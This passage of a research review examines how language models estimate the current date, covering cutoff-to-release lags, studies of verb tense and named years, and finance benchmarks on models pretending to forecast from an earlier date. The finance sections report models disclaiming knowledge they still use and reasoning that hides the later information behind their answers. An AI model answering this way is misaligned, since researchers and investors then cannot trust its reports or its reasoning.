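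The six models in the table with a definite retirement date were in service for between 12 and 21 months, with a mean of 16. That mean is probably too low for recent models because of truncation, the same problem that affects recent epidemic reports. A model from 2025 that will serve for three years has no retirement date yet, so it can't be included in the mean. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, could have retired on October 15, 2026 but was still active in early December. The much older Claude Haiku 3 lasted about 25 months, judging by the date in its identifier.

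Retirement dates also depend on the product. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left them in the API, where they are due to stay until January 2027. The API dates apply to the example model because a developer calls it through an API with no clock.

The date of a call depends on how far into its service the model is. If use is steady over 16 months, the average call comes 8 months after release. If use instead halves every six months over those 16 months, as customers move to newer models, the average is a little under 6 months. Makers could calculate the actual average from their usage records.

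### A date for the example model

With these gaps, the example model can work forward from the point where its knowledge seems to end.

| Step | Assumption | Basis | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge seems to end | – | Few reliable answers about later months | June 2025 |
| Thin coverage | 7 months | Invented growth curve | January 2026 |
| Wait for release | 6 months | Mean of the 18 models | July 2026 |
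| Use so far | 8 months | Half of a 16-month service, with steady use | March 2027 |

The best single estimate is March 2027, 21 months after the model's knowledge seems to end and 14 months after its training cutoff.

That month is the middle of a wide range. The waits in the table have a standard deviation of about 4 months. If use is steady over 16 months, its timing has a standard deviation of 4.6 months, and 5 is a reasonable round figure when the length of service is also uncertain. We can assume a standard deviation of 2 months for the error from thin coverage. If the three errors are independent, their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(2² + 4² + 5²), or about 6.7 months. Treating the total as normally distributed gives an 80 percent range from late June 2026 to early December 2027.

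By the same calculation, the probability that the present is in 2027 is about 57 percent, compared with 35 percent for 2026 or earlier and 8 percent for 2028 or later. "Probably 2027" is a reasonable answer, but "almost certainly 2027" would be overconfident.

The first step, the correction for thin coverage, is the easiest part of the estimate to criticize. With a correction of 3 months instead of 7, as for Opus 4.5, the result would be November 2026. The correction also applies only if the model has judged its cutoff from its own knowledge. If its system prompt gives the training cutoff as January 2026, the model should start from January and add only the 14 months. Adding the 7 months for thin coverage as well would count them twice and give October 2027.

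The example model's training text stops in January 2026, so it can't contain most of the table. The six models from 2025 had a mean wait of 7 months. Before the cutoff, Anthropic had also announced retirements for Claude Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5 and both versions of Sonnet 3.5. Judging by the dates in their identifiers, these averaged about 16 months of service, which again gives 8 months of use. With this older evidence, the estimate would be April 2027 instead of March. But the notices came out in the last seven months before the cutoff, the period that the training text covers least. A developer could avoid this problem by training the model on a short summary of the waits and service periods of earlier models.

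### Indifference, conditionalization and nowcasting

All three methods produce probabilities for the date, but they start from different information.

| | Indifference | Conditionalization | Nowcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The number of matching calls in each period | A prior and the clues in the input | Past waits and service lengths, and a curve for thin coverage |
| Main assumption | Calls with identical inputs deserve equal credence | The prior and the likelihoods of the clues are realistic | The new model's gaps will resemble earlier ones |
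| Possible test | Compare the credences with a complete log of calls | Check logged calls that contain the same clue | Predict the gaps of a later model from those of earlier ones |

These approaches are compatible, and a good estimate uses all of them. Indifference requires the number of calls in each period, which nobody knows in advance but nowcasting can estimate. The resulting distribution can serve as the prior when conditioning on clues such as a version number. Nowcasting supplies plausible service lengths but does not determine whether longer ones deserve extra weight, so the choice between SSA and SIA remains. That choice hardly matters here, since weighting longer services in proportion to their calls raises the average time since release for the six models only from 7.8 to 8.1 months.

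Nowcasting is the easiest of the three to test in public, because makers publish most of the dates but not their logs. The table allows a small test. At the start of 2026, a forecaster using the six models from 2025 would have predicted a gap of about 7 months between cutoff and release. For the eight models in the table from June 2026 onward, the gap averaged 4 months and never exceeded 5. The forecast was therefore about 3 months too long on average. That is small compared with the 14-month error that results from treating a model's cutoff as the present, but the forecast was too long for all eight models.

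### Where the analogy breaks down

The New York Fed's nowcast receives new data every week, while the example model may receive only a single question. In terms of the Kalman filter, every recent figure is missing, so the model can only forecast, with uncertainty that grows with the lag. Clues in a longer conversation help, and some software now supplies the time directly. In October 2026, OpenAI added an experimental option to its service for building agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools. The option is off by default. If a developer turns it on, the model receives periodic reminders of the current time and no longer has to estimate the date.

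When the official growth figure arrives, economists can compare it with their nowcast and adjust their methods. But a user's correction does not change the example model's weights, so the model makes the same guess in the next fresh call. Only the developer can learn from the errors, by comparing logged answers with the dates of the calls and then retraining the model or changing its system prompt.

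Finally, past gaps may not persist. According to the blog's compilation, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about 13 months after its cutoff, but released GPT-5.2 a month later, only about 3 months after its cutoff. Retirements could also come sooner if new models keep arriving every few weeks, but a popular or inexpensive model might stay in service for years. The example model's estimate is fixed when its training ends, so if its maker later doubles the usual length of service, the model will keep using the old figure.

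## What year models take it to be

The example model could place the present around March 2027 by reasoning well about its lag, but real models seem to allow for almost no lag. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses two tests to measure what year a model takes it to be. An associative test infers the year from the verb tense the model chooses, and a declarative test asks the model directly.

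### The year implied by verb tense

In the associative test, researchers give a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and record the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past tense, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. They repeat this for every year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

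The test covered 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. On average, the associative year was 0.85 years away from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based on which month's version of Wikipedia a model predicts best. The associative year was one or two years too early for eight models, matched the cutoff year for four and was a year too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but the result for one model was then January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

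The tense changes so late because past-tense sentences about a year take time to outnumber the earlier present- and future-tense ones. A text from 2010 describes 2012 as the future, for example, while later texts describe it in the past tense. Suppose that people write 100 present- or future-tense sentences about a year by the time it ends, and 60 past-tense sentences about it in each later year. If a model's training text ends in December 2025, it contains 120 past-tense sentences about 2023, 60 about 2024 and none about 2025. Past-tense sentences are the majority for 2023 but not for 2024, so the associative year is 2024. These figures are invented, but they show how the measure can give a year slightly before the cutoff.

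Counts from training text support this explanation. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each tense follows the words "In [year] there". The counts alone gave an associative year of 2020 in a sample from the first stage of pretraining and 2024 in a sample from the second. The models' associative years also moved later between these stages, from 2021 to 2023 for the model with about one billion weights and from 2022 to 2024 for the model with seven billion.

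### The year a model names

The declarative test uses ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The declarative year is the average of the model's answers, rounded to a whole year. At the end of pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave about 6 percent probability to the year it named. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it answered 2023 to all ten prompts and gave that year about 60 percent probability. Its training cutoff is December 2023, and 2023 is also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

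Fine-tuning could have this effect either because it teaches the model to answer questions or because the examples are full of recent years. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on examples with no numbers of 1000 or above. The model still gave the same year every time it named one, but that year was 2021, and its probability was only 19 percent. The researchers then added a constant to every year in the examples, and when the constant was 200, the model answered 2223. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to settle on one year, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

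A model trained this way takes its default year from its data. The example model's training text covers only a few weeks of 2026, so it would probably default to 2025 and be wrong in every call.

### Attempts to change the year

The simplest way to correct a model is to state the year in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. They first fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the current year as 2023, to teach it to use such a statement. The model then named the stated year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its associative year matched the stated year in only 1.7 percent. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent.

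The 1.7 percent, which amounts to six target years, may understate how useful prompting is in practice. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be in that range, and the model was right for half of its 12 years. Some of these matches could be coincidences, because an associative year stuck at 2020 is right when the target is 2020. But a model released in the 2020s has little need to write as though it were 1900 or 2250. The usual lag is one to five years, and the experiment has few targets in that range.

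The researchers also tried system prompts on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. Qwen3.5-27B did best on tense, with an associative year that matched 53.3 percent of the targets, and it named the right year every time. No other model's associative year matched more than 40 percent. Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3.5-9B also named every target year correctly, but its associative year matched only 1.1 percent of them, compared with 36.2 percent for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B.

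The Gemma results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the declarative year is easy to change. Gemma3-12B named the target year in 98.6 percent of cases, but the 27-billion-weight version did so in only 29.6 percent. For Gemma3-4B, the associative year was easier to change than the declarative year (39.9 percent against 23.1 percent).

The researchers also used two methods that change the weights, which is more drastic. One was the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. The other was weight editing, which makes a small, calculated change to selected weights so that a model responds differently to one kind of prompt. They made separate edits for the declarative and associative years. The table gives the results for versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model that were not given a date.

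| Target | Shifted training: declarative | Shifted training: associative | Declarative edit: declarative | Declarative edit: associative | Associative edit: declarative | Associative edit: associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2022 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
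| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it was meant to change and left the other almost where it was. Shifted training looks more promising because it brought the associative year within eight years of three of the later targets, but it apparently muddled the choice of tense in the models shifted to 2041 and 2058. When the researchers scored tense probabilities for all years from 1900 to 2250 against the target, these two models did worse than a model that gave each tense 50 percent in every year, even though their switch in tense came near the right year. Shifted training would be a poor remedy anyway, because it also changes the dates of historical events.

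### A belief about now or a habit of language

Experiments on OLMo 2's internal workings are also evidence against a single belief about the current year, since we would expect changing such a belief to affect both the model's answers and its verb tenses. At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers for each token. In the larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found one direction in these numbers that controls tense. When they took the value along that direction from a sentence about a past year and put it into a sentence about a future year, the model usually switched from future to past tense. A randomly chosen direction did not have this effect.

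They found no comparable mechanism for the declarative year. When they disabled parts of the network, different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The first word of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

The best argument that the associative year reflects a belief is that it is orderly. Past tense gives way to future tense once, near the cutoff, and the pattern holds across many wordings. It even appears in sentences such as "The party was fun in 2019", where the verb comes before the year.

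But a table of word counts has almost the same associative year, and nobody would say the table has a belief about the present. The mechanism also seems narrow. The researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after OLMo 2's cutoff, but the model still favored the past tense. In its early layers, the direction that controls tense also responded to numbers in arithmetic problems, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is".

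Lewis would count the associative year as a belief only if it played the causal role of one. In these small models it affects the verb after a year and, as far as the experiments show, little else, so "habit of language" seems a better description. People also have habits like this, such as writing last year's date on forms in January, but they usually have a separate, correct belief about the year as well. The declarative year is hardly a better candidate for a belief, because it looks like a stock answer learned from the fine-tuning examples.

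This conclusion may not hold for the strongest current models. The experiments on training, editing and internal mechanisms all used OLMo 2 models with one or seven billion weights and a 2023 cutoff. The result for Qwen3.5-27B suggests that some larger models connect a stated year with verb tense much better.

### Outdated facts and missing years

Models may also give old answers to questions about the present, even when they have learned newer ones. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20,148 questions that did not specify a year and that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2, whose training cutoff was September 2022, did best when graded against the correct answers for 2019.

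They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on answers that were correct in 2022, without mentioning any date. On new questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. Stating the year in the prompt and adding a few examples did almost as well, with 27.4. For fine-tuning, they favored questions the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, and they took the test questions from different Wikipedia pages. Most of the gain therefore probably came from knowledge the model already had but did not use by default.

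Zhao and colleagues suspect that there was too little text about the most recent years. When they fine-tuned the model toward different years, 2019 gave the best results, ahead of 2022 and 2023.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar delay when they asked questions about 18 recurring events and posts, such as who last hosted the Winter Olympics. The OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4 percent of prompts and an older answer for 81 percent. After SFT, the models declined to answer 54 percent and gave the current answer to 25 percent. A model can therefore name 2023 as the current year while answering other questions with facts from several years earlier.

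Models can also make mistakes when a question gives a month but no year. Most people would take "December" in such a question to mean the most recent one. In *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, Betley (2025) asked GPT-4.1 the title question and requested a one-word answer. The model answered "Yes", although Obama had left office in January 2017. It also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December.

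GPT-4.1 seems to have guessed which December the question was about, so these answers do not show that it placed the present in Obama's presidency or in the age of mammoths. When Betley asked whether Nazis ruled Germany on December 7, the model gave "yes" a probability of 100 percent, compared with 20 percent for December 12. The model probably associated the December 7 question with 1941, because the attack on Pearl Harbor took place on that date.

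Betley suggests that models find this hard to learn because much of their training text is undated, so they often can't tell which June an author meant. Betley acknowledges that this does not explain why the older GPT-4o more often understood the question as a person would. A commenter on the post proposed that newer models treat short questions with strict instructions as exam questions, and cited reasoning by GPT-5 that seemed to do so. GPT-5 was also more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?", which is better than guessing. The evidence is informal, and another commenter could not reproduce the effect in Claude's app, where the system prompt includes the date. Betley had tested the models without a system prompt.

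### What commercial models answer

Hidden dates make it hard to test commercial models without giving them the date. The practice Willison found with GPT-5 also occurs outside OpenAI. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) queried Qwen3 through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many makers. They left the system prompt empty and turned off tools and internet access, but the model still gave the date as July 10, 2026. Qwen3's standard prompt format does not include the date, so the provider must have added it.

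They also found that a stated date can affect answers that have nothing to do with time. When they changed only the date, from one day of 2024 to another, one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 14 percentage points between the best and worst dates. No date was consistently better than the others. So a change in a model's output after someone states a date does not by itself show that the model has used the date to work out what time it is.

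The available tests of newer models are small. In *what year is it ?* (2026), the software company Opper asked ten models on March 27, 2026 to choose between 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027. Three chose 2026. OpenAI's o3 cited a date at the top of the conversation, another model cited search results, and GPT-5 probably got the date from OpenAI. The other seven gave no sign of having received a date, and all were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.2 chose 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 chose 2025.

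Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to allow for the usual lag between training cutoff and release. It reasoned that its training data extended into early 2025, so the year was probably still 2025. But Anthropic gives its training cutoff as August 2025, and adding the average six-month wait would have led to February 2026. The reasoning was sensible, but the model placed its cutoff too early, perhaps because its training data contained little about the last few months before it.

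This poll recorded one answer per model and did not allow "I don't know", so the exact split means little. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* did offer that option, and DeepSeek V3.2 chose it. In another round, Opper reported 2024 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2026 for GPT-5.5. One participant complained that GPT-5.5 had given the date as May 15, 2026 without evidence, but OpenAI had probably supplied the date.

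A wrong default year can affect a model's work even when nobody asks for the date. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a programmer reported that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches in May 2025, which could easily bring up outdated instructions. Telling it the date seemed to help. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reports that Google's model saw 2025 dates that spring and suggested that the user's system clock was wrong.

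## Whether models know where their knowledge ends

In Opper's poll, Claude Sonnet 4.6 allowed for a lag but placed its own cutoff too early. Any estimate that counts forward from the cutoff will carry the same error. Three dates, which can differ by years, could count as the end of a model's knowledge: the one its maker publishes, the one the model gives when asked, and the one after which its answers stop being accurate.

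### Finding the text a model predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate it for a source such as Wikipedia. They took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected the version of each that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each month's versions, using a quantity called perplexity:

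perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the perplexity. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three families of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, best predicted Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

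Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023, because a new crawl of the web also collects many old copies of pages. Software that removes duplicates misses copies with trivial differences. In one data set, it kept two versions of an article about the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. These problems add to the effect of thin coverage of recent months. Repetition can also make the effective cutoff later. The Pile's makers deliberately included their 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

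The method requires the probability of each token, which is unavailable for many commercial models. It also finds only the version of a page that a model predicts best, which may be much older than the newest fact the model has learned.

### Asking about dated events

A more direct method is to ask about events and see when the answers get worse. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They instructed the models to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and on a sample of 500 questions its grades agreed closely with those of two people.

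To find where the scores drop, the researchers used an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series into periods with different averages. In its usual form, it chooses the breaks that minimize

Σ (score − average score in its period)² + β × (number of breaks)

where β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from adding breaks to fit noise. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. With no break, the average is 1 and the squared errors add up to 6. One break in the middle reduces them to zero at a cost of β, so the algorithm adds it if β is less than 6. A second break would cost another β and gain nothing.

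PELT found several breaks for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different stages of training, for example a main stage that ended in early 2023 and a later one with less text, but newer.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine makers, have their first break on February 19 or 26, 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the makers may all have relied on public web data that became scarcer. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 percent of the questions in the first period and 47 percent in the second, so its lower score may partly reflect caution rather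 than ignorance.

The table compares the three kinds of date for some of these models.

| Model | Maker's date | Date the model gave | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
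| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |

More than half of the 35 models gave a date earlier than their last measured break. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was two years too early. Two other models gave the same date, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that people wrote about at length. All three were probably repeating training text about GPT-3.5. If GPT-OSS-120B took September 2021 as its cutoff and added the 14-month lag estimated for the example model, it would place the present in November 2022, almost three years before its release. A similar error may explain why Google's Nano Banana, in a case mentioned by van Adrichem and colleagues, treated December 2024 as the future despite a documented cutoff of June 2025.

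A correct date is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B gave Meta's official date exactly, but its scores collapsed three months before that date. A model can learn the official date from fine-tuning examples or read it in its prompt, as GPT-4o mini could when OpenAI added a sentence stating the cutoff.

A model's knowledge can also fade gradually before its cutoff. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past values of four US economic statistics. For most of them, the typical error roughly doubled over the year or so before the model's April 2024 cutoff. The model also gave figures for quarters after the cutoff, up to 2027, which were forecasts.

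### What models know and what they claim to know

These dates matter to finance researchers, who often backtest a forecasting method by applying it to past periods and comparing its forecasts with what happened. A language model that learned the outcomes in training can score well without any skill at forecasting. Researchers try to prevent this by using only periods after the maker's cutoff, by asking the model what it knows, or by telling it to answer as of an earlier date.

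In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) test all three safeguards with a benchmark called FinDendro. It contains 2,226 US facts dated from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end stock prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the first published value.

Each fact appears in three tasks. In the first, the model picks a value from a list, such as 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 or 2.8 percent for inflation in June 2023. In the second, each value is listed twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing, so one choice shows both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it. This task has two wordings, one for recalling the value and one for predicting it. The third task uses the prediction wording and adds an instruction to assume that today is the last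 day of the month before the one in question.

Two controls make lucky answers less likely. For 47 percent of the numerical facts, a model could pick the right value just by repeating the previous month's, so Qian and colleagues left those out when measuring knowledge. That leaves 1,007 numerical facts. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78 percent of months, so for these facts they averaged the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged months, which gives someone who always answers "unchanged" a score of only one third. With four options for 1,007 facts and three for 333, pure guessing scores

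(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 76 percent of these 1,340 controlled facts but claimed to know only 38 percent of them. It was right about 95 percent of the facts it claimed to know and 61 percent of those it claimed not to know.

The gap between 76 and 38 percent overstates the difference, because the two figures cover different sets of facts and the first includes lucky guesses. Both problems can be roughly corrected. Qian and colleagues also report how often each model disclaimed knowledge of the controlled facts, which gives the rate at which it claimed to know the same 1,340 facts. If a model either knows a fact or guesses with a 27 percent chance of being right, then a model with accuracy a knows (a − 0.27)/0.73 of the facts.

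| Model | Correct | Known, after removing guesses | Claimed, same facts | Correct when it disclaimed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 29% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models they tested understate their knowledge. After these corrections, only GPT-5 clearly does. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim to know about as much as they do, and Llama-3.3-70B claims to know more than twice as much as it does. A model that claims about the right number of facts can still be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 was correct on 65 percent of the facts it claimed to know and 48 percent of those it said it didn't know, so its claim about a single fact is a poor guide to whether it will answer correctly. Two smaller Qwen models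 claimed to know about 70 percent of all facts, with accuracy not far above chance.

GPT-5's accuracy exceeded its claimed knowledge most for stock prices, where it answered 59 percent of questions correctly but claimed to know the answers to only 5 percent. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure, 55.51. This may be a reasonable use of the word "know", since someone who could not produce that figure unprompted might still recognize it among four options. The distinction between recall and recognition doesn't matter for a backtest, because the model's choice still depends on information from after the forecast date.

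### Claims that outlast knowledge

Qian and colleagues also estimate when each model's knowledge and claims end. They place the end of knowledge at the last quarter for which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. They place the end of claims at the last quarter for which the rate of claims stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

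| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Date the model gave | Maker's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Oct 2024 | Sep 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Jul 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 |

GPT-5's dates agree almost perfectly, even though it is often wrong about which individual facts it knows. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for another seven quarters. Each two-quarter average covers only about 60 controlled facts, giving a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The one-quarter gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o could therefore be noise. Llama's gap is less likely to be noise, because it was still six or seven quarters with an accuracy threshold closer to chance.

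Llama's knowledge therefore ends in mid-2021 by this measure and in September 2023 according to Pęzik and colleagues. Both dates can be right, because an effective cutoff applies to one subject at a time, and one test covers exact monthly figures while the other covers widely reported news. A researcher who wants to backtest stock forecasts should measure the cutoff with stock prices.

A third study of the same model appears to support Meta's date. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "up", "down" and "unknown" as the possible answers. For July 29, 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Gao, Jiang and Yan add the probabilities of "up" and "down"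 to measure the model's tendency to answer as if it remembered the price move. The average of this sum was well above zero for every year up to 2023 and almost zero in 2024.

Gao and colleagues take this drop as proof that the measure reflects what the model saw in training. But a model that had only learned its official cutoff could also answer "unknown" for every date in 2024. FinDendro's results for Llama show that a model can stop answering and stop being accurate at different dates. The direction of the answers is better evidence, because the difference between the probabilities of "up" and "down" helped to predict actual returns before the cutoff, and only on days when the model was likely to choose one of the two.

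### Pretending to be in the past

If a model could ignore everything it learned after a given date, researchers could backtest it on any period. FinDendro's third task tests whether models can do this by comparing their predictions with and without an instruction to pretend it is a given date.

| Model | Claims to know already, without → with the date | Accuracy, without → with the date |
|---|---|---|
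| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

The instruction nearly eliminated claims of knowledge in every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, but it left accuracy almost unchanged in all four. Denying knowledge is not dishonest here, since the prompt asks the model to answer as it would have on that date. But the answers still draw on later knowledge. When asked about the period it knew, GPT-5 labeled 99 percent of its answers as predictions. Those predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for facts after its knowledge ended. An investor who saw only the backtest would greatly overestimate GPT-5's skill at prediction.

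Crane and colleagues found much the same with free answers instead of multiple choice. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast economic statistics using only information available in the middle of the previous quarter. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and often somewhat smaller than those of professional forecasters. Good forecasting could also produce this result, so the researchers looked for more direct signs that the model was using later knowledge. When they asked for the first published figure for GDP growth, the model's answer behaved like a weighted average of that figure (about two thirds) and the revised figure (about one third), which no forecaster could have had at the time.

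They also tested whether the model could identify what was public on a given day. They asked it to play an analyst at 5 p.m. on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014 and name the latest release of 13 economic indicators. For each indicator, it was usually right. But on 20.2 percent of days, most of its answers about at least one indicator named a release that had not come out yet. Many of these mistakes were only a few days off. In early January 2015, for example, the model answered as if the December jobs report had come out on its usual schedule, but the government published it unusually late, on January 9. The model more often made the opposite mistake and missed a new release. When the researchers told it to name a release if it was at least 51 percent sure, it missed fewer releases but named more that had not come out yet.

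Whether an instruction works depends heavily on the model and the task. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used about 300 unexpected events, such as disasters, from 2007 to 2022. They first checked that a model could give the date of an event. Then they told it that today was a week, a month or a year before the event and asked for the date again. A correct answer counted as a leak of later knowledge.

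| Model and prompt | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pretended date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, also told to use nothing later | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pretended date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also told to use nothing later | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, pretended date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
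| Gemini 1.5 Pro, also told to use nothing later | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Leaks are most common for events just after the pretended date. Liu and colleagues suggest that models associate events with periods too loosely to separate dates a week apart. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since "What was the exact date when the ship ran aground?" implies that the accident has already happened, which contradicts the pretended date. A model might resolve the contradiction by treating the pretended date as slightly wrong, and an error of a week is more plausible than an error of a year.

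Asking Gemini afterward whether it had used later information, and having it try again if so, reduced its leaks to between 4 and 20 percent. But no prompt worked on every task. When the researchers asked for notable computer science papers published before a given date, at least 38 percent of the real papers each model listed were too recent, whatever the prompt. Telling GPT-4o to use no later information cut the share of its stock price forecasts that were suspiciously close to the true price from 87 to 7 percent, but the average distance between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about 72 to 491 dollars. The instruction reduced the leaks without making the model forecast as a well-informed person would have at the time.

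All these tests require the correct answer, but Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoid this by comparing a model with itself. They give it figures for US growth, inflation and interest rates, tell it to use no other knowledge from after, say, May 2002, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gives the date as May 2005, when the figures were current, and the other presents the same figures as if they were from early 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts either way.

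The researchers repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed, with especially large differences around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The models mostly interpreted the November 2008 figures as the start of a recession when given the real date, but emphasized the risk of inflation more when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often mentioned no later events, so reading the model's reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

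A model could also fail because it treats some dates differently for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by switching the pretended date between different future dates, since the model has no memories of the future. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually much less than they did between the real and fake dates. They therefore treat a failure as a serious warning rather than proof.

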